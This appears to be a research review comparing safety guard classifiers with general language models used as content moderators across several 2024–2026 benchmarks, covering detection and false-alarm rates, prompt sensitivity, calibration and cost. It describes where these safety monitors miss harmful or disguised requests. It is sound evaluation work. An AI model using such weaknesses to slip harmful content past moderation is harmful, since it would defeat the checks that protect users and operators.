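Most guard developers run each general model with one prompt and report one score. GuardBench suggests that this score can change with the prompt, but nobody has measured by how much. Bassani and Sanchez tried only one alternative policy, which they borrowed from another model and did not tune, so Mistral's best possible score on these datasets could be higher still.

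Swapping the policy changed Mistral's score by 5.2 points on the merged English prompts, which is enough to matter when a guard's lead is small. WildGuard's average lead over GPT-4 on public prompt sets was 1.5 points, and ShieldGemma 9B's was 6.4. If a better policy raised GPT-4's score by even half as much as the swap changed Mistral's, WildGuard's lead would disappear and ShieldGemma's would shrink. A 15-point lead on a benchmark that the guard trained on would probably remain.

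GPT-4 may well respond differently to a change of policy than a 7-billion-parameter model does, though. Its scores fell overall when Rao and colleagues added guidelines to its prompt. But its F1 on OpenAI Moderation differed by 10.9 points between their test and GuardReasoner's, almost twice the difference that swapping policies made for Mistral on that dataset. The prompt may not explain all of that 10.9-point difference.

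A newer experiment on OpenAI Moderation supports the finding for small general models. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that searches the web to expand OpenAI's short definition of a harm into a longer policy. They then tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same texts with different policies. Compared with the definition alone, the longer policy raised average F1 over five types of harm from 75.2 to 79.2 for Llama and from 81.0 to 83.1 for Qwen.

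These gains are smaller than Mistral's, but the baseline already used the definition that OpenAI's labellers had followed. Scores within individual categories also varied widely, which the averages don't show. Qwen's F1 on harassment was 55.1 with six worked examples, 67.0 with the definition, 75.2 with the agent's policy and 78.1 with one written by OpenAI's Deep Research tool. Worked examples lowered the average for both models, although they had helped the first Llama Guard on this benchmark.

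The closest evidence for frontier models comes from a different task. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked general models to judge from records of AI agents' actions whether the agents had behaved safely. They rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving the exceptions to the front, and had three people certify each type of rewrite as equivalent. They then counted how often verdicts flipped and subtracted the flips that occur when a model gets the identical prompt again.

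Among four small commercial models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. Rewording caused no extra flips in GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model tested. Wording may therefore matter less for current frontier models than it did for Mistral, but the policy's strictness and coverage probably still matter. Weng and colleagues object that 31% of GPT-5.6-sol's flips were on clear-cut cases, but the model flipped no more often than it did on an identical prompt, so those flips could be random variation.

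It would be fairer to choose the general model's prompt using separate data and then run the model once on the benchmark. The guard's policy should be chosen the same way, although a different policy may not help the guard. GuardBench ran every guard with its makers' policy and didn't test whether guards can follow another. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that Llama Guard was worse at this than its base model.

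### German, French, Italian and Spanish

Bassani and Sanchez used MADLAD-400-3B-MT, a Google translation model, to translate about 31,000 English prompts into each of four languages. Native speakers rated about a hundred translations per language and gave them an average of more than 4 out of 5. The researchers didn't translate chatbot answers because the translation model struggled with long texts. More than half of the items in GuardBench are these translations, so they would dominate any average weighted by size.

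| F1 (×100) | English | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 81.6 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 70.8 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 82.8 | 72.8 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 85.0 | 81.9 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama Guard Permissive | 84.1 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 81.2 |
| MD-Judge | 86.1 | 68.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.1 |
| Mistral, makers' prompt | 80.4 | 70.4 | 69.7 | 65.9 | 70.9 |
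| Mistral, MD-Judge's policy | 85.6 | 74.3 | 73.4 | 72.0 | 76.4 |

MD-Judge and Mistral with MD-Judge's policy are half a point apart in English, but Mistral is 4 to 6 points ahead in the other languages. They share a base model and a policy, so the gap probably comes from MD-Judge's training, which seems to have made it more dependent on English. This doesn't happen to every guard, since NVIDIA's two versions of Llama Guard also had no multilingual safety training and lost at most 5 points on translated data.

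These scores are less impressive than they look because about 61% of the translated prompts are unsafe. A detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 76, and only NVIDIA's two guards clearly beat that in all four languages. MD-Judge's Italian score implies that it missed at least a quarter of the harmful prompts, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones.

A high share of unsafe items also favors detectors that flag readily, such as Llama Guard Defensive. In English, it had the lowest score of the four Llama Guard versions on XSTest, which tests for excessive caution. Its lead in other languages may partly reflect this tendency, but how much is unclear without false-positive rates for the translated prompts.

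### The leaderboard since 2025

Bassani and Sanchez also publish a public leaderboard, which opened in 2025, and a software library for running the benchmark. The leaderboard averages F1 over six merged sets, one of prompts in each of the five languages and one of English responses. IBM's Granite Guardian models took the first four places and six of the top ten. The best, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, averaged 86.4, compared with 82.2 for Llama Guard Defensive, the best guard from another company.

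IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* presents this as independent confirmation of the company's own models. The benchmark is independent, and the result in other languages is impressive for guards that, according to IBM, were trained only on English data. But the article also describes GuardBench as a test of hallucination and jailbreak detection. The forty datasets label harm and don't include jailbreak attacks, so the ranking is not evidence that Granite Guardian detects hallucinations or jailbreaks.

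Several guards have the same English-prompt scores on the leaderboard as in the 2024 paper, so Mistral can be ranked among the newer entries. With its makers' prompt, Mistral's score of 80.4 would rank thirteenth of sixteen. With MD-Judge's policy, its score of 85.6 would tie for seventh, behind Granite Guardian 3.0 8B at 90.4 but ahead of Llama Guard 3 8B at 82.5 and ShieldGemma 9B at 77.4. ShieldGemma's score is barely above the 76 that flagging every prompt would get, though a poorly chosen threshold could be part of the reason.

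All fifteen leaderboard entries are guards, and nobody appears to have published a frontier model's results on the full benchmark. The library could test one, because it accepts any function that returns a probability of harm for each conversation, and a model that gives only verdicts could return 0 or 1. In October 2025, Bassani and Sanchez added four more datasets and a choice of metrics, including the false-positive rate, so a new run could also report false alarms, which the original paper left out. CircleGuardBench, which also covers prompted general models, is a separate benchmark from White Circle, a company that sells guards.

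## Independent tests on identical items

Most of the comparisons with frontier models described so far come from people who built one of the guards. Two tests from 2026 come from researchers who neither built one of the guards nor work for a company that sells them. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 detectors from 17 developers, mostly on data the researchers had put together themselves. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 models on samples from seven public benchmarks. Within each test, all the detectors classified the same items.

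On plainly harmful text, the best guards and the best general models are about equally accurate. Accuracy varies much more within each kind than between the two, so the choice of a specific model matters more than the choice between a guard and a general model.

### Plain requests and answers

The BELLS-O prompt set has 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of eleven categories, and 300 benign ones. Waibl and colleagues wrote 300 of the harmful prompts by hand, took 420 from existing datasets and generated the other 380 with an uncensored language model. Two of the researchers checked every prompt and kept only the clearly harmful or clearly benign ones. The response set has 1,000 harmful and 300 benign answers to those prompts, all generated by the same uncensored model.

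Every general model got the same short instruction, to output 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, with no list of categories. The researchers turned reasoning off or down to the minimum. The guards used their own formats. Nearly all the detectors judged the full set five times, and the rates below are averages.

| Detection rate / false-positive rate (%) | Kind | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
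| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Guard | 94.9 / 0.0 | 95.8 / 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5 / 0.3 | 94.6 / 0.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Guard | 93.1 / 0.3 | 91.3 / 0.0 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9 / 1.7 | 96.1 / 6.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard | 92.9 / 0.3 | 94.3 / 0.3 |
| WildGuard | Guard | 92.5 / 0.3 | 91.3 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 92.1 / 0.9 | 93.1 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5 / 0.3 | 95.4 / 0.0 |
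| OpenAI's moderation service | Guard | 74.1 / 2.3 | 69.9 / 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 74.0 / 0.0 | 91.3 / 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard | 70.4 / 2.0 | 82.3 / 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 64.6 / 0.0 | 92.1 / 0.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard | 18.3 / 0.0 | 18.0 / 0.0 |

To decide which gaps were statistically significant, Waibl and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which two detectors disagree. Qwen3Guard caught 40 harmful prompts that gpt-oss-120b missed, and gpt-oss-120b caught 23 that Qwen3Guard missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. That would usually count as significant, but the researchers compared ten pairs of detectors, so they required a probability below 0.5%. Within the leading group, no guard differs significantly from a general model on either task by that standard.

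A difference that isn't significant can still be real. Before the correction, the 95% interval for Qwen3Guard's lead over gpt-oss-120b on prompts runs from 0.1 to 3.0 points, so a small lead is quite plausible. On responses, Qwen3Guard and GPT-5.2 are very hard to tell apart, with 23 disagreements going one way and 20 the other.

The researchers ran these tests only among the five detectors with the highest detection rates. On prompts, that excluded GPT-5.2, which trails Qwen3Guard by 5.4 points, with 95% intervals that are far from overlapping. The two Claude models trail by much more. The evidence for a tie on prompts therefore comes from gpt-oss-120b and Ministral 3B, two cheap models with public weights, rather than from the closed frontier models. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026, so newer models could do better.

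BELLS, the benchmark that preceded BELLS-O, had found that general models asked only whether a query was harmful outperformed commercial guards. That is compatible with the BELLS-O result, because the guards at the top of the BELLS-O table are models anyone can download, and the commercial services still do worse. OpenAI's service missed a quarter of the harmful prompts, Microsoft's missed almost half in a single run, and Lakera Guard caught 89.6% but wrongly flagged 20.3% of the benign prompts.

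### What the weaker detectors miss

Llama Guard 4 flagged 42% of the hate speech prompts, 47% of those about cheating, plagiarism and spam, and 50% of those about scams and manipulation. It flagged 87% of the prompts about physical harm and 87% of those about harm to minors.

ShieldGemma 2B caught only 3% of the hate speech and 4% of the sexual content, though its policy covers both. It caught no prompts about hacking or privacy, which the policy doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues had found that the model did equally poorly on ToxicChat, and a set-up mistake seemed the most likely reason. Now that a second team has found the same thing, the cause may be the model's plain yes-or-no verdicts. Google's own scores used the best possible threshold, which these tests didn't.

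GPT-5.2 did worst on hate speech prompts, where it caught 64%, and self-harm prompts, where it caught 67%. It caught at least 82% of prompts in every other category. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 38% of self-harm prompts. On self-harm responses, GPT-5.2 caught 95% and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 89%. The models may treat a message about suicide as a sign of distress rather than as harmful, whereas a response that gives instructions is clearly harmful. They may also miss hate speech prompts because most are statements that don't ask the chatbot for anything. Waibl and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

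### How much the settings matter

Qwen3Guard labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial texts as harmful, while loose mode counts them as safe. In loose mode, its detection rate would be 82.3% on prompts and 88.8% on responses. That would put it behind GPT-5.2 on both tasks and 10 percentage points behind WildGuard on prompts.

Strict mode did not hurt Qwen3Guard's results here because BELLS-O excluded every borderline item. On real traffic it would probably raise more false alarms, but BELLS-O does not measure how many. The lack of borderline items is also why almost every detector in the table has a false-positive rate close to zero. Even a detector with no false positives on 300 benign prompts could have a true false-positive rate of up to 1.3%.

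The general models are just as sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Before the main runs, Waibl and colleagues tried three versions of the instructions on four models, using the same 1,400 prompts.

| Accuracy on prompts (%) | Short instruction | Longer instruction | Longer, with the eleven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9 | 86.1 | 89.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5 | 91.8 | 93.6 |
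| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5 | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |

GPT-5.2 raised almost no false alarms with any of the wordings, so its accuracy corresponds to detection rates of about 92%, 82% and 87%. Changing the wording alone shifted its detection rate by up to ten points, more than most of the leads that guard developers report over general models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy moved in the opposite direction. If it still raised no false alarms with a longer instruction, it caught about 80% of the harmful prompts, which is better than its place in the main table suggests but well below the leaders.

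The researchers used the short version for every model because it is neutral, though they acknowledge that it understates Claude's performance. GPT-5.2 performed best with this version.

 

Reasoning might also have helped the general models, as it helped GPT-4o in Liu and colleagues' test. Waibl and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum because it adds cost and delay, so their results show how well general models work as fast filters but are little guide to their best possible accuracy.

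A closed model's results can also change between tests. GPT-5.2's detection rate on prompts was 4.3 points higher in a run about six months earlier, under the same model identifier, and the researchers couldn't find the reason. With the earlier figure, it would have been level with gpt-oss-120b. Results for the downloadable guards WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which the researchers ran on their own rented hardware, changed by half a point or less. But ThinkGuard, also downloadable, gained 9 points on prompts, mostly because the researchers had changed how they read its output.

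### New prompts, old prompts and a generator's fingerprint

Guards do best on benchmarks that resemble their training data, so it matters how well they detect harmful content in new prompts. BELLS-O provides a rough test, because Waibl and colleagues report detection rates separately for prompts they wrote and prompts they took from existing datasets, such as OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench.

| Detection rate (%) | Newly written prompts (300) | Prompts from existing datasets (420) | Difference |
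|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 91.0 | 97.9 | 6.9 |
| Ministral 3B | 89.7 | 92.3 | 2.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9 | 98.0 | 9.1 |
| WildGuard | 85.0 | 96.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8 | 93.5 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.7 | 79.0 | 22.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0 | 80.6 | 28.6 |

All of these detectors did worse on the new prompts. Across all 24 detectors tested on prompts, the guards lost an average of 12.4 points and the general models lost 10.6. WildGuard and GPT-5.2 lost the same amount. If the guards' accuracy came mainly from familiarity with public datasets, they should have lost much more than the general models. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of prompts cover the categories in different proportions and the general models may also have seen the public datasets. Still, it is good evidence that the better guards can recognise plain harmful requests that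 are new to them.

The machine-written prompts caused a different problem. In the first run, Ministral 3B scored about 97% and won by a wide margin. Because another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts, Waibl and colleagues suspected a fingerprint, meaning regularities in one model's writing that a related model can pick up. None of the benign prompts came from a language model, so a detector could have classified the synthetic ones correctly by their style alone.

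The test was repeated after an unrelated model paraphrased the 380 synthetic prompts. Ministral 3B's detection rate fell from 97% to 94%, a drop of roughly 33 prompts, or 9% of those paraphrased. No other detector's score changed much, so it is unlikely that the paraphrases were just harder to judge.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the evidence is one model in one run. The researchers later checked it by comparing detection on the paraphrased prompts with detection on the other prompts. Ministral 3B did 4.9 points better on the paraphrased ones, but so did Llama Guard 4, which isn't a Mistral model. They couldn't run the same check on responses, where Ministral 3B has the highest detection rate, because they had no human-written ones. Recognising the generator would help less with responses, because the same model also wrote the benign ones.

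A fingerprint could also affect older benchmarks. GPT-4 wrote the plain requests in WildGuardTest and was also one of the detectors tested on them. The WildGuard paper doesn't report any check of whether this raised GPT-4's score.

Waibl and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose the best synthetic prompts, then confirmed them by hand. Haiku later detected 77% of the synthetic prompts and 58% of the other prompts, the largest gap of any detector. The selection may have favoured prompts that Claude models detect easily.

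### Disguised requests

In the BELLS-O tests on adversarial prompts, the median false-positive rate on disguised harmless requests was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general models. The specialised detectors were five products built to spot attempts to trick a chatbot, among them Meta's Prompt Guard 2, rather than guards like Llama Guard. Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised system only on its main task, so they have no results for WildGuard, Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard on disguised requests.

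The four datasets contain 19,049 prompts, of which 1,945 are benign. The researchers count a harmless request as benign even when it is worded like an attack. An attack detector is meant to flag that wording, so part of the gap comes from a difference in purpose. A rate of 50% would still be unusable for an operator who wants to let harmless messages through.

The false-positive rates depend partly on one dataset in which all 836 benign prompts are variations on a single sentence. Without it, the medians are about 44% and 14%, so the gap remains large.

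Lakera Guard caught the most attacks, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of the benign prompts. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the attacks and flagged 15.9% of the benign prompts. The newer GPT-5.4 flagged fewer benign prompts (12.5%) but also caught fewer attacks (86.4%). In five of the six pairs the researchers compared, the newer or larger model flagged fewer benign prompts, but it rarely caught more attacks.

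Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 14.4% of the benign ones. Most of those false alarms came from Anthropic's own safety classifiers, which sometimes stop a request before the model answers. Waibl and colleagues counted these stops as verdicts of "harmful". Excluding them would have lowered the false-positive rate to 3.5%. They did exclude written refusals to judge, which is more careful than the GuardReasoner paper's approach of counting every rejected item as harmful.

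### Misses and false alarms on seven public benchmarks

The systems tested in BELLS-O raise so few false alarms on plain requests that the results show little about the trade-off between false alarms and missed harmful content. Hu's *Safety-Flag* shows more because its items come from benchmarks with many harder cases. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven datasets, half of them harmful, and compared six open general models with four guards. The general models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, so none is a frontier model. Hu also included two small closed models from OpenAI for reference.

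Five of the seven datasets are BeaverTails, XSTest, ToxiGen, WildGuard's data and NVIDIA's AEGIS data. The sixth, ToxiChat, is a set of online dialogues from 2021, not the similarly named ToxicChat benchmark. The seventh, Ethics, contains descriptions of moral and immoral everyday actions. Hu left Ethics out of the guards' results because it has little to do with content safety.

| *Safety-Flag* | False alarms (%) | Misses (%) | Calibration error |
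|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8 | 50.2 | 0.178 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8 | 34.5 | 0.155 |
| WildGuard | 13.1 | 10.9 | 0.092 |
| NVIDIA's Aegis guard | 18.7 | 16.7 | 0.076 |
| Average of six open general models | 32.9 | 18.2 | 0.205 |
| gpt-5.4-mini (with Ethics) | 9.7 | 19.4 | – |
| gpt-4.1-mini (with Ethics) | 5.7 | 24.9 | 0.146 |

Hu concludes that guards raise fewer false alarms than general models, but that several guards miss more harmful content. The false-alarm finding depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 85% of the benign items across all seven datasets. Without it, the general models' average false-alarm rate drops from 33% to about 23%.

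Llama's false-alarm rate depended partly on the question format. Hu posed each item as a multiple-choice question in which (A) meant "flag" and (B) meant "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. For two other models, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B, the swap reversed which kind of error was more common on some datasets. The guards gave verdicts in their own formats, so this problem didn't affect them.

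The OpenAI models make a better comparison, but their averages include Ethics and the guards' don't. gpt-5.4-mini's average miss rate over seven datasets is 19.4%. Even if it had caught every immoral action in Ethics, its average over the other six would rise only to 22.6%. It therefore missed less harm on average than Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma on the datasets they share. It's impossible to tell from these averages whether it missed more than WildGuard.

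WildGuard has the lowest combined error of the four guards, but its training data overlaps with two of the six datasets, which may give it an advantage. ShieldGemma is at a disadvantage on BeaverTails because its policy is too narrow for that dataset's 14 harm categories, and it missed most of the harmful items.

*Safety-Flag* uses the strongest general models only to check its labels. Hu gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the labelling policy and 150 of the items. Their agreement with the existing labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect), was 0.89 and 0.87 respectively. On a balanced sample, that means they matched about 95% and 93% of the labels, well above gpt-5.4-mini's accuracy of 86% on the full set and above the 88% implied by WildGuard's error rates. The comparison isn't fair, because the sample is small, includes Ethics and leaves out ToxiGen, but it suggests that a frontier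 model with a clear policy might beat every detector in the table.

### Confidence and calibration

A detector's score is more useful if it means what it appears to mean. A detector is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. To measure this, Hu sorted the verdicts into ten groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of items in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

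A detector that averaged 95% confidence in every group and was right 80% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.15. The six general models averaged 0.205, and all were overconfident. The guards did better, averaging about 0.13 on datasets without known training overlap.

Overconfidence is easy to reduce. Hu used temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of a verdict by a constant T:

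new P(flag) = 1 / (1 + exp(−L / T)), where L = log(P(flag) / P(do not flag))

With T = 6, a confidence of 99% becomes 68%. The best values of T for the general models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Dividing L by a positive number can't change its sign, so every verdict at the usual threshold of one half stays the same. An operator could therefore largely remove the guards' advantage in calibration with some labelled examples.

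Temperature scaling can't improve how a detector ranks its cases by confidence, which matters to an operator who wants people to review the doubtful ones. Hu simulated sending the less confident half of the items to a reviewer. On the remaining half, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, but OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Three of the four guards were better than the average general model at giving their errors lower confidence than their correct verdicts, but ShieldGemma was worse.

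Both techniques work best with token probabilities. gpt-5.4-mini doesn't provide them, so an operator has to rely on the confidence the model states in words. For the open models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability but somewhat worse at identifying the errors.

### What a miss costs

To choose between a detector that misses harm and one that raises false alarms, an operator has to decide how bad each error is. Hu puts this into a formula for the average cost per text:

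R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of texts that are harmful, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. The table applies the formula to four of Hu's detectors, assuming 5% of texts are harmful.

| Cost per text | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.061 | 0.287 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.063 | 0.218 |
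| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.102 | 0.189 |
| WildGuard | 0.130 | 0.179 |
| *No detector at all* | 0.050 | 0.500 |

If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, ShieldGemma has the lowest weighted error of the four models and WildGuard the highest. If a miss is ten times as bad, the order reverses completely, and WildGuard has the lowest. gpt-5.4-mini falls between the guards in both cases.

Setting λ = 1 makes little sense when harm is rare because, as the last row shows, an operator would do better to switch off all of these detectors. The same objection applies to Hu's finding that OLMo is the best choice when at most 5% of content is harmful. If both kinds of error are weighted equally and 5% of content is harmful, OLMo's loss is 0.120, more than twice the loss from using no detector.

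In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 texts from HarmBench, StrongREJECT, RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails. They favour a high λ, arguing that recall is the critical measure because missed harm is the greater risk. That weighting is reasonable, but recall alone does not measure false alarms. The study covers only guards, so it does not show whether general models are better.

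### Speed and price

In BELLS-O, the typical guard took about a fifth as long as the typical general model to judge plain requests and answers. Part of that gap arose because Waibl and colleagues ran many of the guards on rented machines and timed them without network delay. Among detectors reached over the internet, the specialised ones were still about three times as fast as general models.

The price depends on how the operator runs the guard. The table converts the researchers' costs for the prompt set into dollars per million prompts.

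| | Seconds per prompt | One at a time | In large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.17 | $114 | $2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.19 | $129 | $4 |
| Llama Guard 4 (hosted) | 0.29 | $50 | – |
| Ministral 3B (hosted) | 0.43 | $29 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b (hosted) | 0.72 | $64 | – |
| GPT-5.2 (hosted) | 1.04 | $493 | – |

Running Qwen3Guard on a rented graphics processor, one prompt at a time, costs twice as much as using gpt-oss-120b through a hosting company. With 512 prompts at a time on a cheaper processor, Qwen3Guard costs about a fifteenth as much as gpt-oss-120b and less than a hundredth as much as GPT-5.2. Hosting companies' prices already reflect the savings from batching many customers' requests. The guards' low costs depend on having enough traffic to keep the processor busy, and each prompt has to wait for its batch to finish.

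Waibl and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that specialised detectors were about ten times cheaper than frontier models. In the latest version, they drop that claim and say that cost depends more on the serving set-up than on the kind of detector.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, also compares guards on accuracy and speed, in partnership with NVIDIA. NVIDIA makes guards and the processors that run them, so this test is less independent than the other two. It averages F1 over WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, and times each model on 450 prompts, one request at a time. Artificial Analysis hosted every model itself except OpenAI's moderation service, so the timing results include no closed frontier model. The average favours guards whose training data matches WildGuardTest or ToxicChat.

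## Tests on unfamiliar domains, policies and platforms

Operators often use detectors on subjects and rules that the developers never planned for. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 test guards on such material: technical questions about finance, medicine and law; texts that break written regulations; posts from a social network; and records of chatbot failures. Three of the four also tested general models on the same items. The best general models did far better than the guards on the social network posts and the chatbot failures, but GPT-4o scored below the best guards on the regulations.

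A guard can fail on unfamiliar material for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy. It may have no category for the harm, in which case a fuller policy in the prompt helps if the guard can follow it. It may have the category but be stricter or looser than the benchmark's labellers, which an operator can often correct by moving the threshold. Or the wording may be so unlike its training data that it misses a harm it would flag in plainer language, which usually takes new training data to fix.

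### Finance, medicine and law

In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested guards on harmful requests phrased in technical language. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a cut in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so someone who asks how to hide high haircuts wants help misleading people about the asset's worth. The researchers, who work at the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and benign prompts about them. They trained their own guard, ExpGuard, on most of this material and kept 2,275 prompts for testing, 1,188 of them with responses.

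| | F1, prompts | F1, responses | False-positive rate, prompts (%) | Recall, prompts (%) | Recall if 5% of benign prompts are flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard | 59.3 | 46.5 | 1.4 | 41.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.1 | 84.2 | 9.3 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 17.3 | 9.3 | 0.1 | 10.4 | 54.8 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 | 3.2 | 75.3 | 78.2 |
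| ExpGuard 7B | 93.3 | 92.7 | 2.4 | 89.5 | 91.3 |

The results include no general models, such as GPT, so they don't show which kind of detector is better on specialist text. General models were used to label the data, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max each assigned a category to every item, and the researchers kept an item only if at least two of the three labels matched. Several of the researchers who work in banking then reviewed the finance items, but no specialist checked the medical or legal ones. The reviewers agreed closely with the models' labels (a kappa of 0.89 on prompts), but they could see those labels during the review, which probably raised the agreement.

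Some of the labels are debatable. One prompt labelled harmful asks how to place bets with several bookmakers to guarantee a profit, a practice that Choi and colleagues concede isn't always illegal. A guard may pass this prompt because it applies a different threshold for harm, not because it failed to identify what the prompt asks for.

The last two columns of the table show how much detection depends on the threshold. At its normal setting, ShieldGemma caught about a tenth of the harmful prompts and flagged almost no benign ones. With a threshold that flags 5% of the benign prompts, it would catch more than half of the harmful ones. The original Llama Guard would catch 71% at that rate, much more than Llama Guard 3 would, although the original's F1 at the normal setting is 12 points lower.

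ShieldGemma's results also show that these causes of failure can overlap. Its policy has no category for fraud, and it caught only 1% of the harmful finance prompts. With the lower threshold it would catch 62% of them. The missing category seems to keep its scores low, but the scores still separate harmful financial requests from benign ones to some extent. An operator would need labelled examples from the new field to find the right threshold.

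The best evidence on unfamiliar wording comes from retraining ExpGuard without its specialist data, which lowered its F1 on prompts from 93.3 to 85.3, about level with WildGuard. The retrained model's prompt still listed the same 13 categories, including fraud and unqualified professional advice, so a gap in its policy can't explain the drop. But it also had a third less training data, which may explain some of the drop.

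On responses, F1 fell only from 92.7 to 92.0, so specialist data explains very little of ExpGuard's 15-point lead over WildGuard there. A more likely reason is that the same three general models helped label ExpGuard's training data, so it learned this benchmark's criteria for harmful content.

Guards can also lose accuracy on newly written prompts outside specialist fields. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards and no general models. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell 57.2 points, from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones, while Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points. Newness alone is unlikely to explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because it lost only 6.9 points on the new plain requests in BELLS-O.

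### Written regulations

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the *GuardSet-X* benchmark, earlier called Poly-Guard, from written policies. A software agent gathered more than 150 policy documents, and GPT-4o helped extract over 1,000 rules from them. Language models with weak or no safety training then wrote texts meant to break each rule, and the researchers also had matching texts generated on the same topics that were meant to comply. Each text is labeled according to what the model was told to write, so a detector loses points for correctly judging a text that didn't turn out as intended.

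They tested 19 detectors across eight fields. The only general model is GPT-4o, which appears in the results under the name "LLM Guard".

| F1 (×100) | EU AI Act | GDPR (EU privacy law) | Finance | Law | Messaging platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 13.0 | 16.1 | 23.7 | 11.8 | 33.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 47.8 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 37.0 | 32.7 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 61.2 |
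| Llama Guard 4 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 62.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.7 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 38.7 |
| WildGuard | 56.6 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 76.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 67.9 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 74.5 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 76.8 |

The EU AI Act bans practices such as subliminal manipulation, and the benchmark adds less strictly regulated risks such as bias in insurance. These risks are quite unlike the hate speech and weapons requests that guards usually train on. The first Llama Guard scored 13.0 on this subset and Llama Guard 2 scored 47.8, but Llama Guard 4 scored only 5.3 because it detected just 4% of the violations.

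Even the better scores on this subset are poor. Half of the benchmark's texts are unsafe, so flagging everything would score about 67, and only Granite Guardian 3B beat that on the EU AI Act, by about a point. GPT-4o did no better than most of the leading guards and scored 5.8 points below WildGuard. Llama Guard 2 may outscore its successors partly because it flags more readily. In ExpGuard's test, it flagged 25% of the benign prompts, compared with 9% for Llama Guard 3.

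GPT-4o did better on the three social-media subsets, where it had the highest score of all 19 detectors. Averaged over all twelve subsets in the main results, it scored 70.8, compared with 72.1 for WildGuard and 76.5 for Granite Guardian 3B. Overall, GPT-4o was fairly close to the better guards, but it dates from 2024, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well a current frontier model would do.

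ShieldGemma's score of 1.9 on finance is close to the 2.4 that Choi and colleagues measured on their finance prompts. Two teams using different test data found the same weakness, so a fault in either test is unlikely to explain it.

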